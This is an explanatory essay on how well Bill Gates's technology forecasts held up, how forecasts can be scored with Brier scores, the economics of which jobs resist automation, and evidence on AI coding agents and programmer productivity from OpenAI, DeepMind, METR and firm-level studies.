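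Caswell judged Gates's tablet prediction too generously. At the Comdex trade show in November 2001, Gates said that within five years the tablet would be "the most popular form of PC sold in America", according to Microsoft's *Gates Showcases Tablet PC, Xbox at COMDEX* (2001). A year later, *Tablet PC Walks Through the Gates* (2002) still put this "another five years or so" away. Apple's iPad eventually made tablets popular, but it came out in 2010, well after Gates's original deadline, so his prediction was wrong.

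Caswell was a little unfair to Gates about passwords. She wrote that he thought they would soon disappear. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that he told the 2004 RSA conference that "over time people are going to rely less and less on passwords". That prediction has no deadline and is slowly coming true. In his 2006 speech, he said that the change wouldn't happen overnight, but that corporate systems should and could make it over "a three or four-year period", which they didn't do. Much more recently, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes logging in without passwords, described the ability of virtually every modern device to support this as new.

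Gates kept pushing back his date for speech recognition. In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, he predicted that computers would be able to make sense of an arbitrary spoken sentence within ten years, according to a database of early internet predictions at Elon University. In October 1997 he said the industry would perfect the technology within another ten years, as quoted in Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008). Speaking at Carnegie Mellon University in *College Tour* (2008), he said that in five years people would do more searches by speaking than by typing. He also joked that computer scientists had missed the date for speech recognition by only "a couple of decades or so". Techdirt objected that better software wouldn't be enough, because an office full of people talking to their computers would be unbearably noisy.

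### Hopes, and views he didn't hold

Caswell quoted no forecast about Windows phones. The closest is from a 2005 interview, introduced in Neowin's *Gates sees big dollars in little devices*, in which the reporter wrote that Gates saw a future where Microsoft could quickly take market share from Nokia. As chairman of a company that sold phone software, Gates could hardly have said anything else. He later called losing to Android his "greatest mistake ever", as Ritschel (2019) reported in *Bill Gates says letting Google launch Android was his 'greatest mistake'*, but he was talking about his own mismanagement, which led to a huge business failure, and not about a failed prediction.

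His real forecast about phones was good. In May 2005, when Apple's iPod dominated portable music, he said its success wouldn't last and that he would "bet on the mobile phone for sure" as the device people would use for listening. The Mac Observer's *Bill Gates: Cell Phones Will Overtake MP3 Players* (2005) relayed the remark from a German newspaper.

Gates's supposed prediction of a paperless office is mostly a headline writer's invention. The Seattle Times printed an extract from *The Road Ahead* as *The Future According To Bill Gates* (1995), with a subheading that had him envisioning "a paperless society". In the second sentence of the extract, Gates wrote, "Paper will be with us indefinitely". He expected digital documents to replace many printed ones, though "not for quite some time", and thought that for at least a decade a long text would be easier to read on paper than on a screen.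 Amazon released its Kindle e-reader twelve years later, so his estimate was rather good. He did campaign to get rid of paper forms, a much smaller ambition than getting rid of paper, and wrote in *Bill Gates' New Rules* (1999), an extract from his second book, that Microsoft had cut its own forms from more than 1,000 to 60.

Gates did talk as if everything would revolve around the PC. In a keynote speech, *Toward a Digital Age*, he said that the PC connected to the internet would revolutionise the very mechanism of capitalism. But twelve years before the iPhone, *The Road Ahead* also described a smartphone, which it called a "wallet PC". It would fit in a pocket, hold digital money, replace keys, show maps and store photos of the children. Microsoft's own product fell short of this forecast. GeekWire (2025) thought the name hinted at the problem, because Microsoft at first tried to shrink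 the PC when it needed a new kind of device.

### The predictions that came true

Other journalists have reviewed the same books and speeches and reached very different verdicts. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 15 predictions Bill Gates made in 1999* (2017) took its list from a business student's blog, which called the forecasts in *Business @ the Speed of Thought* "eerily prescient". The first prediction on the list was that websites would compare prices for shoppers automatically. LoveMONEY's *23 predictions Bill Gates got right, and 7 he got wrong* is also mostly favourable. By contrast, none of the seven predictions Caswell reviewed was a clear success.

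Microsoft (1999) published a summary of the book when it came out, before anybody knew which forecasts would succeed, so it is a better source for judging them. The summary lists seven big changes. Five have largely happened, at least in rich countries: office workers use computers for almost everything, most households have a computer, most have a fast internet connection, e-mail is as ordinary as the telephone, and bills and news mostly arrive electronically. The sixth was half right. Gates correctly expected digital devices to take over photography, music and video, but he expected a separate device for each purpose, and phones have replaced most of those. The seventh, that notebook computers would turn into pads for handwritten notes, repeats the tablet forecast.

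Five and a half out of seven is an impressive score, but none of the seven predictions had a date. Gates did set one for *The Road Ahead* as a whole, writing that virtually everything he had described would be broadly available in developed countries "within 20 years," according to Elon University. He also said he would surely be wrong about which uses would catch on quickly. By 2015 most of what he described was available. GeekWire's reviewer found that the misses were mostly about what people would want. For example, people could check from home whether a vending machine has their favourite drink, but hardly anybody wants to.

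The pandemic warning is his most famous success. In a 2015 TED talk, Gates said that if anything killed over ten million people in the next few decades, it was likely to be "a highly infectious virus rather than a war", as GeekWire reported in 2020. The World Health Organization has since estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Gates had predicted only what kind of disaster was likely to kill that many people, not that one would happen. It was still the more useful kind of forecast, because governments could have acted on it without knowing the year.

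### What he expected of AI

In 1995, when he was 40, Gates doubted that he would live to see programs that recreated even some elements of human intelligence. GeekWire quotes him as writing that "every prediction about major advances in artificial intelligence" had been too optimistic. He says he has since seen AI pass a biology exam and outdo him at programming.

He was too cautious again a few years ago, if the reports are right. Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* reports, without quoting him, that before OpenAI released GPT-5 he had predicted that its GPT technology had reached a plateau. His comments on the models of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that. He has also been too hopeful, admitting in 2020 that in the 1990s he had been "probably too optimistic" about digital assistants.

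His forecasts about which work machines would take are the most relevant to the reported list, and their record is not encouraging. In 1999 he told companies to "make knowledge workers out of every employee", because computers and robots were best at repetitive work. According to Windows Central, when he proposed a robot tax in 2017, he named driving and warehouse work among the first jobs to go. He now expects software, customer service and office work to go before most manual work. If he is right now, he had the order wrong in 2017, and his 1999 advice was to move people into the kind of work that machines would take sooner. Few experts did better, but his record is a reason to be wary of any list of safe jobs attributed to him, even one he had really made.

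### Is there a pattern?

For some of the technology, Gates predicted the right direction but got the timing wrong. Elon University records another example from the 1994 Comdex show, where he said that cars offering face-to-face video calls would be commonplace in ten years.

It has two problems. Caswell set out to find failures, and a list of failures can't show how often Gates is wrong. "Right direction" is also partly an illusion, because almost any undated technology forecast that hasn't come true can pass as early. Gates would count as wrong about the direction only if he had bet against something that then succeeded. He did this with Linux, the free operating system, and with Google. He conceded at Davos in 2004 that he had misjudged their rise, but neither is among Caswell's seven.

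A better sample would take every forecast from one occasion, hits and misses alike. The 2001 Comdex speech will do, leaving out the tablet, which is the reason people remember it. Gates also said there that instant messaging would grow even faster than e-mail and that many homes would have two or three PCs, but he didn't say how fast or how many. Four other forecasts had both a date and a figure:

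- Three-quarters of American homes would have a PC by 2010. He was right. The US Commerce Department put it at about 77 per cent.
- The number of e-mail addresses would quadruple in ten years. This was probably about right, though the counts are rough.
- Spending on e-commerce would grow at least thirtyfold in ten years. American online retail sales grew roughly sixfold.
- Technology would bring productivity gains double those of the 1990s. Nothing like that happened in the United States.

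Gates got two predictions right and two wrong, and both misses were too optimistic. Every one of these numbers rose, as he said it would, but in 2001 it was easy to predict that e-commerce would grow. The useful part of the forecast was how much it would grow, and he got that badly wrong.

A simpler explanation for his early dates may be that he was selling something. He predicted the tablet's success while showing prototypes, and he predicted the end of passwords within three or four years on the same day that a Microsoft smart-card product went into testing. When he had less to sell, as with pandemics or with AI in 1995, he wasn't overly optimistic. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but if it's right, his old deadlines are a poor guide to how accurate his predictions are now that he has no product to launch.

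Gates's own rule is that people overestimate the change in the next two years and underestimate the change in the next ten. His 1995 and 1997 forecasts for speech recognition were exceptions, because they were too optimistic even over ten years.

### How to score a forecast

To mark a forecast fairly, you need an event that everybody will recognise, a date and a probability. The usual method is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened:

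Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 each time.

You can learn very little from one score, since events with a 90 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in ten. An average over many forecasts is more informative. A person who always says 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. If the same person is right only half the time, the average is 0.41, much worse than if they had always said 50 per cent. Squaring the errors makes overconfidence raise the score sharply, and in the long run nobody can improve their average by claiming to be more or less sure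 than they are.

Gates gave a deadline for solving spam but no probability, so there is no way to tell how well his forecast scored. His Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.81 if "will be solved" meant 90 per cent, but 0.25 if he privately thought the chance was 50 per cent and exaggerated for his Davos audience.

The reported list can't be scored at all. It has no date, no probability and no agreed meaning of "safe". Here is one way to repair the item about biologists:

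*There is an 80 per cent chance that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will count at least as many biological scientists in May 2031 as in May 2026.*

A forecaster who gives that an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. The 80 per cent is invented, and somebody who cared more about pay or openings for graduates would choose a different event. Testing the word "only" would take far more work, because it covers every other occupation, and the bureau counts roughly 800 of them.

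### Two famous forecasts about jobs

The best-known estimate in this field is that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They asked machine-learning experts to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using features of each job such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity it needs, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Anything above 70 per cent counted as high risk.

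Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" gave probabilities, which Gates never did, but its time frame was only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It estimated whether machines could do the work, not whether people would lose their jobs. The paper explicitly made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but newspapers reported it as a forecast of mass unemployment.

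Thirteen years on, that version looks bad. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. The model gave accountants a 94 per cent chance of being automatable, and there are more of them now. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, looked at the tasks individual workers did and got 9 per cent, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, because most people in a "high-risk" occupation also do things that are hard to automate. But two decades won't be up until 2033, and AI is now far better at accounting than anything available in 2013. The model's estimates for programmers also varied with the job title, from about 4 per cent for developers of applications to 48 per cent for computer programmers.

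Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the opposite mistake in 2016 by giving a date but no probability. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hinton's five-year estimate ran out in 2021, and his ten-year estimate runs out in late 2026. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, although it used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

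People make this defence of Gates, and it may be good enough for an engineer, but it is not much use to a student. Training as a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored Hinton in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 and found hospitals short of radiologists. A doctor who took his advice would have given up a well-paid career because of a forecast that Hinton still thinks was right about the direction.

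## What protects a job from automation?

A job that is difficult for AI is less protected than people tend to assume. Employers automate a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, but five things can prevent that or keep people employed anyway. The rest of the job may depend on a task that AI can't do. Customers may buy much more once the price falls. Computing power may be too scarce to use for the work. The law may require a person to do it, or the buyer may want one. Economists can explain when each protection holds, but they can't turn that into a list of safe occupations.

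### When a machine takes over a task

Economists usually analyse automation task by task, as Autor, Levy and Murnane did in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). A firm automates a task when a machine costs less per unit of output than a worker. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, each invoice costs the firm $3 in labour. The firm will automate the task if software can process an invoice for $1, but not if it costs $4, however capable the software is.

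In the model that Autor and colleagues built, computers and people are interchangeable at routine tasks, meaning those a machine can do by following explicit rules. The price of computing sets the wage for this work, so people can keep doing it only if they accept lower pay as computers get cheaper. Some workers move into tasks that computers can't do, where cheap computing makes people more productive and relative pay rises. American data fit the model fairly well. Between 1970 and 1998, employment shifted from occupations heavy in routine tasks towards those that involve analysis or dealing with people. Industries with a lot of routine work in 1960 also tended to adopt computers faster.

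Firms can also choose augmentation, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when this is more attractive than full automation.

According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended the task model by separating the automation of old tasks from the creation of new ones in which people have the advantage. New tasks matter a lot in practice. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. But new tasks protect workers in general more than they protect anyone's present job, since an opening for drone technicians does little to help a laid-off clerk.

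### One task that holds up the rest

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although most of its other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. As Demir, Fieler and colleagues (2020) write in *O-Ring Production Networks*, the value of a firm's output drops dramatically if a single task fails.

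The quality of a product can be calculated by multiplying together the quality of each task that goes into it. If a product needs ten tasks and a worker does each at 99 per cent of perfect quality, the product reaches 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If a machine then does one of the ten at 50 per cent, the product falls to about 46 per cent, though the average quality of the tasks is still 94 per cent. An employer who looked only at the average would automate that task and roughly halve the product's quality.

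*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, good work by the machine also makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable, so pay can rise under partial automation. Exposure scores that average over tasks will therefore overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

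The same argument may explain why computers haven't changed the economy more. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog, quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desk computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near that much more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is also the best version of the press's argument that biologists' jobs are safe from AI.

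One limit of this protection is that few people may keep the remaining task. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that automation raised wages and cut employment in occupations where it removed the easier tasks, because the remaining work required more expertise. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks, for example, fell by a third between 1980 and 2018 while their real hourly pay rose by nearly 40 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Autor and Thompson also found that wages fell and employment grew where automation removed the expert tasks.

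Researchers disagree about the effects of automation that lowers the expertise a job needs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes work by Klein Teeselink and Carey on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, in which this kind of automation predicted both stagnant wages and job losses. Autor and Thompson's findings imply lower wages but more jobs. Both sets of findings suggest that it matters which tasks AI takes, which a plain exposure percentage doesn't show.

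Another limit is that customers may stop needing the task. Bank tellers are the standard example of a job that survived a machine. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Schickling (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard, argues that this made the effect on employment much milder than people had feared. Then customers began to bank on their phones, and many no longer needed the rest of the teller's work, whether or not a machine could do it. Branch closures spiked, according to the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller jobs have fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010.

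The protection can also end suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and finds that automating one step is much more worthwhile if AI can also do the steps next to it, because nobody then has to take over partway through. Small improvements in AI may therefore change very little for years, until quality passes a threshold and the firm automates a whole run of steps at once.

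### Demand that grows as prices fall

Automation usually makes a product cheaper, and if sales then grow by more than output per worker, the industry needs more workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) shows that this happened in American cotton. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew.

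The size of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen assumes that competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost per unit, p = w/A, where w is the wage and A is output per worker. The number of workers is then the quantity customers buy at that price divided by output per worker, or L = D(p)/A.

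Suppose AI takes over 60 per cent of the labour in a service, such as preparing tax returns, at negligible cost. The remaining labour per return is 0.4 of what it was, and so is the price. If the elasticity, e, stays constant, customers buy 0.4^(−e) times as many returns. Multiplying the two gives the new level of employment:

Employment = 0.4 × 0.4^(−e) = 0.4^(1−e) of its old level

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 1.6 times as much and employment falls to 63 per cent of its original level. At 2, they buy 6.25 times as much and employment rises to 250 per cent. The same technology can therefore reduce employment in one market and increase it in another. At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment does not change. Gates's forecast that software engineering will lose jobs, but fewer than other fields, amounts to a guess that the elasticity for software is relatively high but still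 below 1.

The assumption that the price falls as far as the labour cost is a strong one. Most firms also pay for rent, equipment and materials. If labour is only half the cost of the service, removing 60 per cent of it cuts the price by 30 per cent, and the result looks very different:

| Elasticity | Employment if labour is the whole cost | Employment if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 48% |
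| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 2 | 250% | 82% |

In the right-hand column, even an elasticity of 2 doesn't save every job; that would take about 2.6. A firm without competitors might not cut its price at all, and employment would then fall to 40 per cent of its original level whatever the elasticity. The formula also assumes that wages stay the same, but an industry that needs two and a half times as many trained people would probably have to pay them more, which would push the price back up.

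Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen estimates that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. A cheap shirt is worth much less to somebody who already owns dozens than to somebody who owns one. American weaving mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports and partly because the market was already saturated.

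The assumption most likely to fail with AI is that people keep some of the work. With an elasticity of 2, under the formula, employment rises to ten times its old level when AI does 90 per cent of the labour and to a hundred times when it does 99 per cent, but falls to zero at 100 per cent. The hundredfold figure is not credible, but the drop to zero is, because demand for a service creates no jobs if people do none of the work.

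Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. He expected most automation to remain partial for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at much of what people do. That was a reasonable judgement in 2019, but it is much less certain now.

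### Scarce computing power

People could keep some jobs even if AI were better at everything. The argument comes from David Ricardo, who explained in 1817 why a country gains from trade even when its partner makes every product more efficiently. The more efficient country should concentrate on the goods where its lead is greatest. In the same way, if an hour on a cluster of AI chips can earn $500 when used to design batteries or save $25 when used to replace a waiter, the owner will rent it to the battery company, and the waiter will keep the job.

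*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models wages in a world where computers can do all valuable work but computing power is limited. In that world, the wage for any piece of work can't exceed the cost of having computers do it. If an hour of bookkeeping takes five units of computing at $4 each, no bookkeeper can earn more than $20 an hour. If the price falls to $1 per unit, the ceiling falls to $5. Better algorithms also lower the ceiling, because the same work then takes fewer units.

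Scarcity therefore protects the job much better than it protects the pay. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI, and earn what they used to. But this guarantee covers workers' total wages, so a translator could still lose most of her income. The share of national income that goes to workers also falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the workforce doesn't.

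Restrepo's model divides work into bottlenecks, without which the economy can't keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. He lists energy production and science as possible bottlenecks, and hospitality and live performance as supplementary work. Of the jobs on the reported list, energy experts and biologists would then face competition from AI because growth depends on their work, while athletes might not.

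Restrepo had called it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, but Fortune (2026) reported him as arguing that most human work won't be. His model also allows for a world where all work is a bottleneck and computers do some of everything.

Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the billions of people in the workforce. The comparison is very rough, since software doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to process an invoice. Companies are also adding chips quickly, and Restrepo cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴, so the protection that scarce computing power gives jobs could weaken for a very long time.

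### Law, licences and liability

The law can keep a person in a job that a machine could do. In many places, only a licensed engineer may sign off on a building's structural plans, and a firm can't build without that signature, however good its software is.

Liability can protect a job when AI's additional errors would cost a firm more than it saves in fees. Suppose an engineer charges $500 to check a design, AI charges $5, and a missed fault costs the firm $10 million. If the engineer misses a fault in one of every 50,000 designs, the expected cost of those errors is $200 per design, for a total of $700. If the AI misses one in every 10,000, its errors cost $1,000 per design, for a total of $1,005, so the engineer is cheaper overall. A power company liable for blackouts can make the same calculation when deciding whether to automate its control room.

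*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) builds this idea into an index of occupations. The index combines a score for what AI can do with a score for business risk, and a high risk score rules out automation however capable the AI is. That rule is an assumption, so the index can't be used to measure how often business risk stops firms from automating.

Liability stops protecting the engineer once the AI is reliable enough. If the AI matches the engineer's error rate of one in 50,000, its total cost drops to $205. Licensing protects the job for longer, because a legislature has to change it and the profession will lobby against that. But a rule that an engineer must sign every plan doesn't set how many engineers a firm must employ.

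### Buyers who want a person

Sometimes the person is part of what the customer is paying for, as with athletes and with some live music, restaurants and religious services.

Restrepo doubts that this protection extends as far as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether anybody would still insist on a human. He then asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". I suspect he expects most people to say no, and he is surely right about the sick child. Therapy is less clear, because being understood by another person may be part of the cure for some patients.

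A job's protection from automation depends on whether buyers want a person to do the work or only want the result. A parent with a sick child will accept whatever makes the child well, while a baseball fan wants to watch human players. Many services fall in between, and customers will pay only so much more for a person. They might pay an extra dollar for coffee from a human barista but not an extra ten.

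Even a strong preference for human workers doesn't guarantee them a good living. If AI pushes millions of people out of office jobs, many will look for work in occupations where humans are still preferred, and the added competition will hold wages down. In Restrepo's model, people keep some supplementary work because workers are so plentiful that automating it isn't worth the computing power.

### Why "AI can't do it yet" is the weakest ground

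In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave two examples of tasks that computers couldn't do: driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through several cities, and banks have software that reads cheques. The economists had limited their claim to "at present", and they were right that nobody could write down the rules for these tasks. Engineers instead built systems that learn from examples. The paper mentions such systems in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little role.

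Exposure rankings have become outdated in a similar way. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) compares its scores with those of Frey and Osborne and reports a "polar inversion" in exposure over roughly a decade. A student who chose a career that the older ranking rated as safe could have graduated to find it among the most exposed in the new one.

People can also lose their advantage at a task gradually, without any breakthrough. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that the productivity of machines and other capital on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. At that rate, machines' productivity relative to workers' doubles roughly every 24 years. If a person can do a task today for half of what a machine would cost, the two would cost about the same by around 2050, and AI may well improve faster than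 past machines did.

High pay doesn't show that a job is safe either. In Restrepo's model, workers with a skill that the economy needs and computers lack earn a premium because the skill is scarce. When AI can do the last task that requires the skill, the premium disappears and the wage drops at once if computing power is plentiful. So a rising salary might mean that a job is safe, or that it is the last bottleneck and AI companies have a reason to automate it.

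The other four protections can survive an AI that does the work perfectly well, although demand protects a job only if people still do at least part of the work. The protections can also differ within an occupation. For example, a census would count both a translator of washing-machine manuals and a court interpreter under "interpreters and translators". The translator works for a manufacturer that wants the cheapest accurate text. If AI supplies it, the manufacturer may order manuals in twenty more languages without giving the translator any more work. The interpreter works in criminal trials, where the law may require a qualified person and a mistake could send somebody to prison.

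## Are programmers safe from AI?

Programmers are less safe than the reported list suggests, although AI has so far changed their work much more than it has reduced their numbers. The occupation will almost certainly survive the next few years, and experienced developers are still well paid. People looking for a first programming job are much worse off, but AI is only one of several likely reasons.

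### The best case for safety

A shop that wants to let customers cancel orders on its website has to decide what happens if the parcel has already left, or if the customer paid with a gift card that has since expired. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can write the code for whichever rule the shop chooses. But somebody has to notice that the shop needs a rule and check that the code follows it. In AI Engineer's *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), Benoit Schillings, a research executive at Google's AI laboratory, describes a shift from writing code to specifying, verifying and designing systems.

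Someone also has to answer for software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Few customers would accept that an AI wrote the code as an explanation for such a failure.

Cheaper software may also create demand, as Gates expects. A dentist who would never pay $50,000 for a custom booking system might pay $2,000.

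The person who specifies and checks the software needn't be a programmer, which is the weak point in this case. The shop's manager knows more about gift cards than a programmer does, and could explain the rules to an agent directly. Programmers also rarely need a licence, so they have much less legal protection than structural engineers. Their jobs depend mostly on how often agents still need expert help.

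### What agents can do alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, based on how its own researchers use coding agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) explains the basic method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

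The averages combine very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training for problems, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical work in the same company, so "programmer" is too broad a category for a forecast.

Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so these tasks aren't a random sample of programming. OpenAI cautioned that the researchers' choices may have changed between March and October, so part of the improvement could come from people learning what agents are good at.

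Even so, doubling the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent can more than quadruple the time saved. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and it lets agents try all of them. Checking each result takes half an hour, and a person redoes the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the team spends 281 hours instead of 300, and the 19 hours saved are hardly worth the trouble. At 46 per cent, it spends 212 hours and saves 88. At 90 per cent, it would need only 80 hours, most of them for checking.

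Google DeepMind's figures look less dramatic. In October 2026 the laboratory reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Across Google, AI generates 75 per cent of new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. These figures suggest that programmers are handing over the work of writing code much faster than the responsibility for it.

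OpenAI counted tasks that people had handed to agents, while DeepMind counted changes to code, so OpenAI's 46 per cent and DeepMind's remaining 12 per cent don't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as independent. A developer would presumably count as steering or contributing whether they typed one correction or rewrote half the change.

DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If he is right, the 88 per cent figure may soon be out of date.

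Agents are also expensive when people use them heavily. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The median American software developer earns roughly $530 per working day, so an employer paying list prices for $2,400 of AI a day would need each developer to do the work of five or six people to break even on wages. Most programmers use far less, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents, but cost may protect some jobs for a while.

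In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would rather give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount than lose its AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, nevertheless reported the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Both could be true if humans remain central but work in smaller teams.

### Do programmers get more done?

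Early experiments found large productivity gains. According to a review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), programmers in a 2023 trial finished a task 56 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. Later field experiments found that AI raised developers' output by 26 per cent on average, and by more among those new to their employer. But *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites two smaller before-and-after comparisons in which the number of code changes stayed the same.

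The best-known negative result comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. In early 2025, it found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks in their own open-source projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

METR began a second experiment that August, which eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Those who had taken part in the first study now needed 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits needed 4 per cent less time with AI, and their confidence interval also included zero.

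METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Leaving out a few such tasks can make the measured saving much smaller. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI saves 52 per cent of the total time, but an experiment that leaves out the long task would measure a saving of only 10 per cent.

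Surveys avoid this problem but have a worse one, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported working three times as fast at the median, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier results.

In the newest experiment, everyone had the same task of speeding up a script that trains an AI model. People using a newer Claude model needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older one achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This was a pilot with a single task, and nobody worked without AI, but it suggests that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

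A company's total output matters more for employment than how fast one person works. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code, project tasks and meetings. Firms adopted AI at different times, so they could compare early adopters with firms that hadn't yet done so. After firms introduced AI agents, developers added 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pieces of code for review. But the number of finished tasks and projects didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent.

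Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. Slower reviews can offset the time saved by writing code faster. Suppose developers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, 20 per cent reviewing it, and the rest on planning and meetings. If AI makes the writing five times faster, the whole job takes 68 per cent as long as before. If reviewing also takes 50 per cent longer, the job takes 78 per cent as long as before, which means output rises by 28 per cent.

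DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reports an even wider gap in an MIT study of 100,000 developers, where the amount of code rose about 17-fold but the amount of software rose by only about 30 per cent.

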